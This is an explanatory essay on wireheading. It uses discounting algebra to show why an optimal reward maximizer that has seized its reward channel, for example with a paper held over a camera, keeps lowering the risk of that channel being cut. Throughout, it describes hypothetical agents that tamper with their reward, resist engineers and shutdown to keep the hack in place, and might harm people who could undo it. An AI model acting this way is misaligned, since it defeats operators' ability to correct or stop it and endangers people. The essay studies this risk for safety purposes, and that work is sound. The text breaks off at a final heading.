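# Why a reward maximizer keeps protecting a reward channel already at its maximum

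## Reward, discounting and a seized reward channel

In reinforcement learning, a branch of artificial intelligence, a program called the agent learns to act from a numerical score. After each action it receives a number called the reward, and its objective is to collect as much reward as it can over time. The reward channel is the path by which the reward reaches the agent, such as a sensor, a wire or a piece of software. An agent capable enough to interfere with this channel could raise its reward without doing the task the reward was meant to encourage. This is usually called wireheading, after experiments in the 1950s in which rats could stimulate their own brains through implanted electrodes. According to AISafety.info, some of the rats kept stimulating themselves until they died of hunger or thirst. Whether a program that maximizes reward would neglect itself in the same way is disputed,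 and the dispute depends on some fairly elementary mathematics.

### Reward, return and value

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto set out the standard definitions in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, the third chapter of their textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2018). At each time step, the agent is in some situation and picks an action. One step later, it receives a reward and enters a new situation. Rewards can be any numbers, but a scale from 0 to 1 keeps the arithmetic simple. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action, or the probability of each action, in every situation.

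An action that pays well now may spoil what comes later, so the agent needs a way of adding up rewards that arrive at different times. The usual way is to discount them. Each further step of delay multiplies the weight of a reward by a fixed number γ (gamma), the discount factor, which is at least 0 and less than 1. (Sutton and Barto call it the discount rate.) The discounted sum of all rewards from now on is the return:

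G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Here R₁ is the next reward, R₂ the one after it, and so on. With γ = 0.99, the next reward counts in full, a reward 69 steps later counts about half as much, and one 500 steps later counts less than a hundredth as much. With γ = 0, only the next reward counts, and Sutton and Barto call such an agent myopic.

Discounting also has a technical job. An agent that received reward 1 at every step, and simply added the rewards up, would have an infinite total, and infinite totals are no use for comparing one policy with another. With γ below 1 the total is finite. If every reward is 1, then

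G = 1 + γ + γ² + γ³ + …

In the series G = 1 + γ + γ² + …, the terms after the first add up to γ times the whole series. So G = 1 + γG, which gives G = 1/(1 − γ). This is 10 for γ = 0.9, 100 for γ = 0.99 and 1,000 for γ = 0.999. No policy can do better, because no single reward exceeds 1. When γ = 0.99, the next reward contributes 1 of the 100 points, and later rewards contribute the other 99.

The future is rarely certain, so the agent maximizes the expected return, which is the average return over possible futures, weighted by their probabilities. The value V of a situation under a given policy is the expected return from that situation. If an action is equally likely to lead to a reward of 1 at every step or 0 at every step, its value at γ = 0.99 is 50. As in the series above, the value of a situation is the expected next reward plus γ times the expected value of the next situation. An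 optimal policy gives the highest attainable value in every situation.

There may be more than one optimal policy, and which policies are optimal can depend on γ alone. An exercise in Sutton and Barto's chapter, with its rewards halved here to fit the 0-to-1 scale, shows both points. An agent repeatedly chooses between two routes. The left route gives a reward of 0.5 and then 0, and the right route gives 0 and then 1. A myopic agent goes left. An agent with γ = 0.9 goes right, because a reward of 1 one step later is worth 0.9 to it. At γ = 0.5 the two routes have equal value, so either choice is optimal. More generally, an agent whose options all tie can do anything, including nothing, and still be optimal.

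### The box, the camera and the paper

Sutton and Barto treat the computation of reward as external to the agent and not something it can change at will, because the reward defines the task. This convention is harmless for writing problems down, but it may not hold for a machine in the same room as its reward channel. An agent that can move objects may be able to move the cameras, cables and keyboards that carry its reward.

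In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) considered an agent that might take over a keyboard because its reward is whatever number someone enters there. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) generalized the problem in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*. They argued that when people send a large reward to signal that something in the world is satisfactory, no observation can refute the conclusion that the sending of the reward satisfied them.

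Their example, which they also explain in an article for The Conversation, starts with a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 to report how good the world is. The report is always right, which sets aside the difficulty of measuring such a thing. A camera films the display, and the agent receives the number in the picture as its reward. The hope is that an agent that maximizes the number will improve the world.

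The agent has to learn from experience where its reward comes from. The reward could equal the number on the box or the number in the camera's picture, and the agent's experience fits both hypotheses equally well because the two numbers have always agreed. The agent can easily test them by putting a piece of paper with a different number between the camera and the box. The reward then matches the number on the paper, which rules out the box hypothesis. From then on, the way to get the highest reward is to keep a paper marked "1" in front of the camera.

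A reward maximizer has reason to run the experiment because the possible gain is much larger than the possible loss. Suppose, for illustration, that the box shows 0.6 and will keep showing it, so leaving things alone yields a total discounted reward of 60 at γ = 0.99. If the camera account is right, a paper marked "1" raises this total to 100, a gain of 40. If the box account is right, the agent wastes one step and loses at most 0.6. The experiment is therefore worth running if the agent gives the camera account a probability above roughly 1.5 per cent.

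This explains why an agent might do it but doesn't prove that every agent would. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen lists the assumptions. The agent must form hypotheses at least as well as people do and plan rationally under uncertainty, experimenting must require little sacrifice, and the agent must not start with an overwhelming bias toward the box account. Cohen thinks a chess program would fail the last condition because "reward comes from winning" is far simpler than an account involving planet Earth and a computer simulating a game on it. On this view, a rational chess agent would not use any moves to test the difference. These assumptions affect whether an agent seizes the channel. What an optimal agent does afterwards is a separate question, which can be studied by assuming the paper is already in place.

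While the paper stays in place and undisturbed, the reward is pinned, meaning that it is 1 at every step whatever else the agent does. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, model this formally with a function that maps the true reward to the observed one. For a sensor fixed at 1, the function returns 1 for every input. Their model covers only a single action followed by a single reward, so it contains no later rewards for the agent to lose.

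Over many steps there is such a stream, and it can be interrupted. A cut is any event that ends the pinned reward. Someone may take the paper away, so that the agent keeps running but its reward is again whatever number the box displays, or someone may switch the agent off. The hazard, h, is the probability at each step that a cut comes before the next reward. A protective action is any action that lowers the hazard, such as taping the paper down, waiting quietly until a suspicious engineer has gone home, or stopping the engineer.

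A camera with a paper in front of it isn't much use for watching the room. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that when an agent and its reward function share observations, tampering with those observations can deprive the agent of information it needs. The example therefore works best if the agent has other sensors and can still notice the engineer.

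### Other things called wireheading

Putting a paper in front of the camera is one way to seize an external channel. The agent's reward function, the rule that turns an input into a reward, stays the same, and only the input is false. Everitt and colleagues describe a hypothetical self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver, uses it to appear to be at its destination, and stops driving.

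An agent might instead rewrite its own reward function. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a grid game in which the agent is supposed to gather diamonds and leave rocks alone. One tile sets the reward for a diamond and another sets the reward for a rock, and each reward flips between −1 and +1 when the agent stands on its tile. A standard optimal agent sets both to +1 and then collects everything. But an agent that evaluates future events by its current reward function gains nothing merely from adopting a more generous one. Everitt and colleagues trace a design of this kind to work by Jürgen Schmidhuber in 2007.

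An agent whose reward depends on its beliefs about the world, and not directly on its sensors, could also raise its reward by rewriting those beliefs. Bill Hibbard proposed such rewards in 2012 as a remedy for sensor tampering. A cleaning robot that loses reward whenever it sees dirt can avoid the loss by closing its eyes. If its reward depended instead on believing that the floor is clean, closing its eyes would not help. Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019) reply in *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents* that a robot able to edit its own memory could overwrite its belief about the floor.

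The word "wireheading" has no settled meaning. The forum post *Clarifying wireheading terminology* reserves it for tampering directly with the reward signal before it reaches the learning algorithm, such as by setting the memory register that holds the reward. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) applies it to any manipulation of the process that measures reward, but not to exploiting a badly chosen measure that works as designed. The argument about protection applies whether the agent seizes the register or a camera used to measure reward, because the agent can hold either at the maximum and somebody else can undo it. The argument is less clear for agents that rewrite their reward functions or beliefs. An agent with a new reward function may no longer be maximizing the same thing, and an agent that has overwritten its beliefs may have lost track of what threatens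 it.

### Optimal policies and trained networks

An "optimal policy" is a mathematical ideal, the solution to a maximization problem. The term does not mean a policy that is good from anyone else's point of view, or a neural network that engineers have trained with rewards. Sutton and Barto stress that real agents can only approximate the ideal. Backgammon, for example, has about 10²⁰ positions, and they estimate that solving it exactly would take thousands of years on the fastest computers of the time.

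A real agent can fail to seize a reward channel when an optimal policy would seize it. Majha and colleagues ran planning agents on grids between 7 and 20 cells wide. In one version, a blue tile replaced the normal reward with the largest number the software could safely handle, about 10¹⁶. The agents had limited computing power and did not always discover what the tile did, but they used it consistently once they were allowed to plan far enough ahead. Trained agents can also seize a channel when an optimal policy would keep working on the task. In *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026), agents trained with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, relieved their simulated needs by wireheading and left the task unsolved, although solving it was optimal at every setting the researchers checked. A result about optimal policies therefore does not by itself predict what a trained system will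 do, and how closely trained systems resemble such policies is an empirical question.

### The question and two answers

Suppose the paper marked "1" is in front of the camera, and the agent's reward is at its maximum and will stay there until a cut. Does an agent following an optimal policy have anything left to do?

On one view it does not. The reward cannot rise any further, so the agent has what it was after and can sit idle.

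On the opposing view, the agent keeps protecting the channel because the channel could still be cut and some actions make that less likely. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* gives the example of an agent that has glued a photograph over its camera and might then eliminate anyone who could remove the photograph.

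## Why an avoidable risk of losing the reward lowers value

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue that an agent that has tampered with its reward and maximizes the sum of its future rewards must also make sure that nobody switches off its computer or ends the tampering. They add that it needs a supply of electricity and replacement parts. A few lines of algebra lead to the same conclusion, and also show how strong the agent's preference for protecting its reward channel is and what that preference depends on.

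### The value of a stream that can end

Suppose the paper marked "1" is in front of the camera and a reward of 1 is certain to arrive next. After each reward, there is a probability h of a cut before the next one. For simplicity, suppose the agent receives nothing after a cut.

Let V be the value of this situation. The next reward contributes 1. With probability 1 − h the channel survives, and one step later the agent is in exactly the position it is in now, with value V, which the delay discounts by γ. With probability h a cut comes and the rest is worth 0. So

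V = 1 + γ(1 − h)V

and solving for V gives

V = 1/(1 − γ + γh)

With h = 0 this is 1/(1 − γ), the value of an endless stream of ones. Any hazard above zero makes the denominator larger and the value smaller. For γ = 0.99 the values are:

| Hazard per step (h) | Average number of rewards before a cut | Value (V) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no limit | 100 |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 99.02 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 90.99 |
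| 0.01 | 100 | 50.25 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 9.17 |

Until the cut, the reward is 1 at every step in every row and cannot rise. The agent still has something to do whenever it can lower h, because lowering h raises the value.

A hazard of 0.01 halves the value even though a cut is on average 100 steps away. A 1 per cent chance at each step of losing all later reward affects the sum in almost the same way as a 1 per cent discount. At γ = 0.99 the agent already discounts by 1 per cent per step, so the hazard roughly doubles the discounting.

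### Discounting as a risk of ending

In the equation for V, the hazard and the discount factor appear only as the product γ(1 − h), so an agent with γ = 0.99 and a hazard of 0.01 puts the same value on the stream as an agent with γ = 0.9801 and no hazard.

This is an instance of a standard result. MIT's *Markov Decision Processes* (2024), a chapter of course notes, interprets discounting either as a preference for money now over money later or as a probability 1 − γ that the process ends at each step. An agent that faces this risk and adds up its rewards without discounting has the same expected total as an agent that discounts and faces no risk. Shwartz, in *Death and Discounting*, states the equivalence for decision problems in general and treats the discount factor as a model of how long the process will last. According to Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting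 and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, the two calculations give the same value for every policy, situation and action, so the same policy is best under both.

Engineers can use the equivalence to choose γ. *Economic Model Predictive Control as a Solution to Markov Decision Processes* (2024) considers a process with one time step per hour and a 70 per cent chance of lasting 20 years. That is 175,200 steps, so γ raised to the power 175,200 must equal 0.7, which makes γ about 0.999998. At this γ, a pinned reward would be worth about 491,000 with no hazard, about 998 with a hazard of 0.001, and about 100 with a hazard of 0.01. When γ is this close to 1, the value is roughly 1/h, so making the channel ten times safer makes it nearly ten times as valuable. An agent with a lower γ would gain less from the same protection.

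But the equivalence may not hold when the agent's actions affect the risk. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (Dewanto and Gallagher, 2021) gives someone shutting down a robot as an example of an ending that γ can represent. It adds that this reading applies to endings that do not depend on the agent's actions, and that a fixed γ may be inaccurate for endings that do, which include a shutdown the agent could prevent. It is therefore useful to let γ cover impatience and any risks the agent cannot influence, and to use a separate number, h, for the risk that its actions can change.

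In *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026) build a risk that depends on the agent's actions into the objective. Each action in each situation has its own probability of continuing, which multiplies both the reward and the discount factor. They use this framework to train controllers for simulated bodies, including a humanoid with 90 muscles. Exceeding a limit on joint torque, for example, lowers the probability of continuing.

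In an ordinary discounted problem that never ends, adding the same positive constant to every reward raises the value of all policies equally and changes no decision. When survival depends on the agent's actions, however, the constant adds more to the value of policies that survive longer, so even a pinned reward can give the agent a reason to act. Milosevic and colleagues reward their humanoid with 1 minus a measure of effort, and they show that the 1 is already an incentive to survive.

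If an agent's reward is pinned at its maximum until the channel is cut and is zero afterwards, its value is proportional to the probability that the channel is still intact at a randomly chosen step. Each step is γ times as likely to be chosen as the one before it. At γ = 0.99, this probability is about 91 per cent for a hazard of 0.001 per step and about 50 per cent for a hazard of 0.01. In this case, maximizing reward is the same problem as maximizing the channel's survival.

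### Comparing two actions

The hazard has been constant so far, but the agent's actions can change it. Suppose a suspicious engineer is in the room. The agent can keep still (action a), with a hazard of 0.001, or keep moving (action b), with a hazard of 0.01. The next reward is 1 in either case.

Write Q(a) for the value of taking action a now and following an optimal policy afterwards. Let V be the value one step later if the channel is intact, and C the value one step later if a cut has happened. C was 0 in the calculation above, but it could be higher, for instance if the agent goes on receiving the number on the box. Then

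Q(a) = 1 + γ[(1 − h(a))V + h(a)C]

and the same equation holds for b. Subtracting one from the other removes the 1, and what remains is

Q(a) − Q(b) = γ · (h(b) − h(a)) · (V − C)

If the agent will be careful at all later steps, V is 90.99. With C = 0, the difference is 0.99 × 0.009 × 90.99, or about 0.81. One careless step lowers the agent's value by about four-fifths of a full reward, even though the reward on that step is no smaller.

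Carelessness at every step lowers the value from 90.99 to 50.25, a loss of 40.74. That loss is the loss from a single careless step, about 0.81, multiplied by 50.25, which is also the expected discounted number of careless steps before a cut.

A single careful step is worth less to an agent that will be careless afterwards, because V is then only 50.25 and the step gains about 0.45. The safer the channel will be later, the more the agent stands to lose by risking it now.

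The formula multiplies three factors, and the preference for the safer action disappears only if one of them is zero. The discount factor γ is zero for a myopic agent. The difference in hazard is zero if there is no risk, or if nothing the agent does affects it. V − C is zero if the agent expects to do just as well after a cut. In all other cases where a cut would be a loss, the safer action is strictly better, so an optimal policy cannot pick the riskier one. Even if the hazards differ by only one in a million, the safer action's advantage at these numbers is about 0.00009, and an exactly optimal policy still chooses that action when doing so gives up no reward.

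Doing nothing is one of the actions being compared, and it carries its own risk of losing the reward. It may well be the safest choice while the engineer is in the room. An optimal agent would then sit idle as a precaution, and would stop if another action became safer.

An agent that still earns its reward by working has to weigh a higher reward now against a greater risk of losing it later, and may sometimes accept the risk. Once the reward is pinned at 1 whatever the agent does, that trade-off disappears. If C does not depend on the action either, the policy can increase value only by lowering the hazard, except where protection itself interrupts the reward.

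### The same problem in machine maintenance

Machine owners face a very similar decision. In Kamien and Schwartz's *Optimal Maintenance and Sale Age for a Machine Subject to Failure* (1971), a machine's output is worth the same at any age, but the machine becomes more likely to fail as it ages. Preventive maintenance makes failure less likely, and once the machine fails, the owner can only junk it.

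Dogramaci and Fraiman (2004) set out the equations of this model in *Replacement Decisions with Maintenance Under Uncertainty*. Extra maintenance effort u, between 0 and 1, multiplies the machine's natural hazard rate by 1 − u. A working machine brings in a steady revenue, less the cost of the extra effort, and a failed one brings in its junk value. An interest rate discounts both.

The machine's revenue corresponds to the pinned reward, its junk value to C, and the maintenance effort to a protective action. Maintenance helps only by making a breakdown less likely, and does not increase the machine's output. Some of the effort may go into the machine's surroundings, and Dogramaci and Fraiman give the example of better lighting to reduce accidents. They restrict the model to cases where extra maintenance takes no time away from production, much as a pinned reward stays at 1 while the agent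 protects it. One difference is that the owner plans to sell the machine at some date, whereas the agent's rewards have no planned end.

*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a robotics textbook, includes an exercise that can be solved by hand. A machine earns $100 in any week it runs throughout, and nothing in a week it fails. Maintaining a running machine costs $20 and lowers its chance of failing that week from 0.7 to 0.4. Repairing a broken machine costs $40 and also leaves it with a 0.4 chance of failing that week. A replacement costs $150 and is certain to run for its first week. The owner starts with a new machine and wants the highest expected profit over four weeks.

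Working backwards from the last week shows that the best policy is to maintain a running machine in every week after the first and to repair a broken one, which gives an expected profit of $204. In the second week, a failure costs the owner $120, of which $100 is lost revenue and $20 is the extra cost of repairing the machine the following week instead of maintaining it. Maintenance lowers the chance of failure by 0.3, so it is worth 0.3 × $120 = $36, which is more than the $20 it costs. This is the same calculation as the comparison of actions a and b, except that maintenance has a price and future profits are not discounted. A failure here also loses the current week's revenue, whereas the agent's next reward was certain.

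*On reachability of Markov decision processes* (2023) describes a maintenance problem in which a machine cannot be repaired once it breaks down. A repairman can treat the deteriorating machine in two ways, which lead to breakdown with different probabilities, and the best policy minimizes the probability of failure. A reward maximizer also takes account of when the failure comes. If the agent can never get the hazard below 0.001, a cut is certain to happen eventually under every policy, and an agent that cared only about whether it happened would have no reason to prefer one policy to another. An agent that maximizes discounted reward still prefers a later cut, so it has reason to protect a channel that it is sure to lose.

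### How much reward the agent would give up

An optimal agent can choose protection even when it has to give up some reward to get it. Suppose the hazard is 0.01 and the agent could lower it permanently to 0.001 by building a locked enclosure around the camera and the paper. The agent has to take the paper down to build the enclosure, and it receives no reward until the work is finished. For simplicity, suppose no cut can happen during the work.

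If the agent leaves things as they are, its value is 50.25. If it builds for n steps and then collects reward through the safer channel, its value is 0.99ⁿ × 90.99. The two options are about equal at n = 59, since 0.99⁵⁹ is 0.553 and 50.25/90.99 is 0.552. An optimal agent would therefore go without any reward for up to 59 steps to make later rewards safer, but not for 60.

The agent collects 0 at each of those 59 steps when it could have had 1. It is maximizing expected return, which is higher with the enclosure, but its behavior would look like a failure to maximize reward to someone who watched only those steps.

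The longest acceptable project falls to 29 steps if the hazard stays at 0.01 during the work, because the agent might lose the channel before it finishes. The limit rises to about 1,700 steps if the work is safe but the agent is more patient, with γ = 0.999.

### Why the agent never has enough

An agent that has already received a million maximum rewards still has reason to protect its reward channel, because the return contains only rewards from now on. The past rewards are the same whichever action the agent takes next, so they cancel out of every comparison. The agent therefore differs from a person who has saved enough for retirement and may reasonably stop taking trouble over money. With γ = 0.99 and a hazard of 0.001, the value is 90.99 after the first reward and still 90.99 after the millionth.

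The retirement comparison fails because a retiree can spend savings later, while this agent cannot store reward to use after its reward is cut. If it could, the stored reward would be part of its future and belong in C.

MIT's notes explain that if an agent might stop running at each step with probability 1 − γ, its expected future lifetime is the same after surviving a step as it was before. They also include a theorem that discounted problems without an end date always have an optimal policy that doesn't change over time. So if taping down the paper is strictly the best action today, it would also be strictly the best action in the same situation a million steps later. Taping the paper down changes the situation, so the agent doesn't need to do it again and can turn to the next risk it can reduce.

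This steadiness depends on the form of the discounting. With a constant γ, an agent choosing between a reward of 1 at some step and a reward of 1.1 one step later makes the same choice however far off the two steps are. Fedus and colleagues credit the economist Robert Strotz with showing in 1955 that, among discount functions that depend only on the delay, only exponential ones have this consistency. By contrast, many people would take $1 million today over $1.1 million tomorrow but would choose the $1.1 million if the dates were 365 and 366 days away. An agent that discounted in this way might plan to build its enclosure next year and then put it off when next year arrived. It would still prefer the safer of two actions if neither reduced its immediate reward, provided that it gave later rewards some weight.

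The calculations so far assume that the agent knows the hazard rate. An agent that doesn't know it should become more confident in the channel the longer it goes without a cut. Fedus and colleagues use a model, due to Peter Sozou, in which the agent's initial uncertainty about the hazard rate follows an exponential distribution with mean k. After t steps without a cut, the expected hazard rate falls to k/(1 + kt). If the agent starts with an expected rate of 0.01, this is 0.005 after 100 steps and 0.001 after 900. The expected rate never reaches zero, so the case for protection weakens but doesn't disappear.

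### What the argument assumes

The constant hazard, the worthless aftermath and the particular values of γ only make the arithmetic easier. The conclusion itself, that an optimal agent will act to protect its reward channel, rests on five premises:

1. The agent maximizes expected future reward. An agent that stops at "good enough" has a different objective.
2. Later steps count, so γ is above zero. Cohen and colleagues discuss myopia, which removes this premise, among the proposed remedies for agents that intervene in their own reward.
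3. The agent believes that a cut is possible. Its choices depend on the hazard it expects, which may differ from the real one. It might guard against an engineer who has no intention of touching the paper, or ignore one who is about to remove it.
4. A cut would leave the agent worse off, so that V is greater than C.
5. Some available action lowers the risk at an acceptable price.

The agent in this calculation protects its stream of rewards. Bengio and colleagues speak of self-preservation, but the list does not include a desire to survive. Removing the paper can be a serious loss even though it leaves the agent running. Being switched off matters only because it also stops the rewards.

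The premises also don't determine what form the protection takes. Bengio and colleagues suggest that an agent in this position may have an incentive to disempower or eliminate people. Whether it does depends on the fifth premise, particularly on which actions are open to the agent, how far each lowers the hazard and how much reward each gives up. If keeping still until the engineer leaves is as safe as attacking the engineer, the agent has no reason under the formula to attack. But if attacking is even slightly safer and loses no reward, an exactly optimal policy is to attack, because the reward doesn't depend on whether the engineer is harmed.

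## When doing nothing would be optimal

The idle view is summed up in the "Lebowski theorem", named after the unhurried hero of the film *The Big Lebowski*. According to the blog post *The Lebowski Theorem of Machine Superintelligence*, the cognitive scientist Joscha Bach proposed in a tongue-in-cheek tweet that no superintelligent AI will "bother with a task that is harder than hacking its reward function". Bach was countering stories like the philosopher Nick Bostrom's, in which an AI with the goal of making paperclips turns the Earth into paperclip factories. The post also quotes an earlier version of the idea from Stanisław Lem's 1971 novel *The Futurological Congress*, where a clever enough machine first works out whether it would be easier to do its task or get out of it.

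### A hack that is easier than the task

The forum post *The Lebowski Theorem* sets out the serious argument behind the tweet's joke, using the example of an AI that counts smiles through cameras and maximizes the count. The AI could convert the solar system into tiny smiling faces. It could also feed the cameras pictures of smiles, or raise the number in the counter, which would be faster and less likely to go wrong. For almost any catastrophe that would raise an AI's score, there seems to be some hack that would raise it with less effort.

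In another forum post, *Artificial intelligence wireheading*, an occasional reader of AI safety discussions wonders whether advanced systems would therefore tend to "brick" themselves. A bricked system has learned to raise its own reward number and no longer responds to commands or pursues anything else. Developers would need safeguards around the reward to keep an advanced system working, and those safeguards would become less effective as the system became more intelligent.

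Menezes (2016), in *Non-Evolutionary Superintelligences Do Nothing, Eventually*, gives a formal example of this idea. A program solves a sliding-block puzzle, scoring 100 for the correct arrangement minus one point for each move. Its highest possible score from the starting position is 98, in two moves. Menezes then lets the program replace its scoring function with one that returns infinity for every arrangement. No score can beat that, so the program makes the replacement, makes no further progress on the puzzle and "becomes inert".

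If this is right, a reward that the AI can hack makes the AI safer. The AI would become able to reach its own reward before it could do great harm, and would then stop. Making the reward harder to reach would therefore be a mistake. Menezes accepts this and argues that better protection makes a designed superintelligence more dangerous, because it leaves more time for something else to go wrong first. Menezes also argues that people expect machines to want to survive only because every creature they know evolved to want this.

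Many people who object to the Lebowski argument deny that the agent would hack its reward at all. *The Lebowski Theorem* quotes Stephen Omohundro's 2008 example of a chess machine that aims to win as many games as possible and keeps a tally of its wins in memory. Changing the tally directly wouldn't win any more games, so the machine leaves it alone. But an agent that maximizes the reward it receives is more like a machine whose goal is to make the tally as high as possible, and the Lebowski argument may well be right about what such an agent does up to the moment of the hack.

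Effort matters to a reward maximizer only if it reduces reward, so the slogan is a much weaker guide to what the agent does next. It seems to favor idleness, since putting a paper in front of the camera is easier than putting it there and guarding it. But a pinned reward is 1 at every step however busy the agent is, whereas every move in Menezes's puzzle takes away a point. The puzzle also ends with a single score, so the program has no later rewards to lose.

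The infinite score also matters, because even a one-in-a-million chance of an infinite reward has an infinite expected value, which no precaution could raise. With any finite maximum, precautions can raise the expected value. If the largest reward the software can handle is 10¹⁶ and γ = 0.99, a hazard of 0.01 per step roughly halves the value of the reward stream, just as it does when the maximum is 1.

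### The operators can undo the hack

The usual reply to the idle view is that operators can still reverse an agent's reward hack or switch the agent off. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) gives an example. An agent that plays chess through a text interface finds a bug that lets it submit a command instead of a move. It uses the command to replace its utility function, the rule by which it scores outcomes, with one that always returns 1. After that, the agent "only needs to make sure that no one reverts" the change.

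Steven Byrnes makes the same reply in the forum post *Reward Button Alignment* (2025), but describes a worse outcome. Byrnes imagines developers who get an AI addicted to a physical reward button and then offer to press it in return for work. A capable enough AI would want to seize the button and wipe out humanity so that nobody could turn it off. Byrnes calls the developers' plan terrible, although it might produce useful work while the AI was too weak to take the button.

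A commenter on *The Lebowski Theorem* compares two options for the agent. If it hacks its reward and does nothing else, people will turn it off in a few days. If it also builds a second AI to look after its reward, it can stay at the maximum until the sun burns out. Suppose the maximum reward is 1 per step, each step lasts an hour, γ is 0.99, and "a few days" means three. Then doing nothing after the hack is worth about 51.5, and building the second AI as well is worth about 100.

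The reply also makes the safety valve look less useful. An agent that guards its hacked reward is dangerous to people who might interfere with it. An agent that sits idle is useless to its developers, who will presumably switch it off and build another whose reward is harder to hack.

Everitt, Filan and colleagues describe two possible outcomes for such an agent. In the worst case, it cares only about surviving to keep enjoying its reward. In a more benign case, it does not care whether it is shut down. They leave open the exact conditions for each outcome, but these are fairly easy to state for an agent whose reward is fixed at its maximum.

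### When all actions tie

A safer action's advantage over a riskier one is proportional to the difference in the risk that the reward channel is cut. So if an agent cares about later rewards and would be worse off if the channel were cut, doing nothing is optimal only when no other course of action would make the channel safer, now or later.

Doing nothing is optimal for an agent that assigns zero probability to a cut, whatever it does. Every policy then has a value of 100 at γ = 0.99, so precautions add nothing.

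Doing nothing is also optimal for an agent that expects its reward to be cut off but can't do anything about it. Suppose the only threat is that a power company may disconnect the building, with probability 0.01 at each step, and the agent has no influence over the company or the supply. Its value is 50.25 under every policy, about half of what it would be with secure power. A large expected loss gives the agent no reason to act unless some action would reduce it. But the agent must also be unable to gain influence later. An agent that can do nothing about the power supply today, but could spend the day learning to build a generator, has a protective action available.

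Everitt and colleagues mention that an agent has no reason to tamper with its reward function if that function already gives the maximum reward in every state. A pinned reward does not meet this condition, because it is at its maximum only while the channel is intact.

When all actions tie, an optimal agent may do nothing, but it may equally well spin in circles or attack the engineer. The idle view therefore needs a reason why the agent would choose idleness over the other optimal actions. The tie may also be only partial. An agent that believes it is safe from everyone else may still know that tearing down its own paper would end the reward, in which case only the actions that leave the paper alone are tied.

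When several actions tie for best, designers can settle the choice with a tie-breaking rule. If the agent takes the first tied action on its list, and "do nothing" is listed first, it will be idle. If it picks at random among ten tied actions, it will be idle about a tenth of the time. A rule that prefers the least effort also makes the agent idle, and is probably closest to how people imagine a contented machine.

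Results about agents that can rewrite their own code can depend on how the agent chooses between equally good actions. In Bill Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), an agent modifies itself only if this strictly increases its value, since there seems to be no point in making the effort otherwise. Hibbard proves that an agent with this rule will not modify itself. Everitt, Filan and colleagues instead let the agent break ties arbitrarily. They note that Hibbard's result establishes only that some optimal policy leaves the agent unmodified, and they prove that, for one kind of agent, every optimal policy makes only harmless changes. The argument that a reward maximizer will do nothing when all actions tie has the same gap, because doing nothing is only one of many optimal policies.

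A tie-breaking rule applies only to exact ties. If guarding the paper is better by even a billionth of a unit of reward, an exactly optimal agent will guard it, even if it breaks ties in favor of least effort. Subtracting a small penalty from the reward for each effort would be different, because it changes the values being compared, and the agent would have to weigh the penalty against the gain. Rounding can also create ties between values that actually differ. Numbers near 100 in the common 32-bit format are about 0.000008 apart, so a program that stores its values in this format cannot represent a much smaller advantage. But such a program only approximates an optimal policy.

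### How certain the agent would have to be

An agent that learns from experience will not easily become certain that its channel is safe. Suppose it assumes that the hazard is the same at every step but has no idea how large it is, and so treats all values from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Statisticians call this a uniform prior. For a given hazard h, the probability of n safe steps in a row is (1 − h)ⁿ, and the average of this over all values of h is 1/(n + 1). By the same reasoning, the probability of n + 1 safe steps in a row is 1/(n + 2). Dividing the second figure by the first gives the probability that the next step will be safe when n safe steps have already gone by, which is (n + 1)/(n + 2). So the hazard the agent expects at the next step is

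1 − (n + 1)/(n + 2) = 1/(n + 2)

This probability is one half before the agent has seen anything, one in a hundred after 98 safe steps, and about one in a million after a million safe steps. It keeps shrinking but never reaches zero.

After a million safe steps, the remaining risk is very small. If the hazard stayed at one in a million, the value of the reward stream at γ = 0.99 would be about 99.99, which is 0.01 short of the maximum. (The expected hazard will keep falling, but the difference is negligible over the period that matters to this agent.) The agent would not give up even one reward to remove the remaining risk, since it would lose 1 and gain 0.01. But if another strip of tape would reduce the risk without giving up any reward, an exactly optimal agent has to apply it. Applying the tape is strictly better than doing nothing, so a preference for idleness that only breaks ties would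 not change the choice.

Starting with more confidence doesn't change the conclusion. Suppose the agent initially thinks there is an even chance that the hazard is exactly zero, and otherwise has the uniform prior. After n safe steps, its expected hazard is 1/(n + 2)². After a million steps this is about one in a trillion, and the loss is about a hundred-millionth of a reward, which is still above zero. A safe step is possible under any hazard below 1, so no run of safe steps can rule out every positive hazard. An agent that is certain the hazard is zero must have been certain from the start, or have learned in some other way that a cut is impossible.

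Some formal models assume that the agent is never certain. In the framework that Everitt, Filan and colleagues use, the agent assigns a positive probability to every possible percept, meaning everything it could observe or receive at the next step. If one possible percept includes a reward of 0, the agent can never rule it out. But the agent may still be helpless, because the assumption does not guarantee that any action would make that percept less likely.

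The agent may also learn less from a long safe record than it seems. If it guarded the paper throughout the million steps, it has learned that the channel is safe under guard but much less about what would happen if it stopped, and it needs to compare the two to decide whether to relax. The calculation also assumes a constant hazard, but a million safe steps are weak evidence about what a newly hired engineer will do.

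Even an agent with a single task may keep working because it doubts that the task is done. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) discusses giving an AI the primary goal of shutting itself down, as a failsafe in case it is more powerful than its developers expected. Conitzer stresses that the shutdown button must really shut the AI down. Otherwise the AI might press it repeatedly, or acquire lots of resources to make sure it had pressed it. A working button prevents this because no agent remains to act on the doubt. An agent whose reward is pinned at its maximum keeps running, so it can keep taking precautions.

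### Editing the expectation instead

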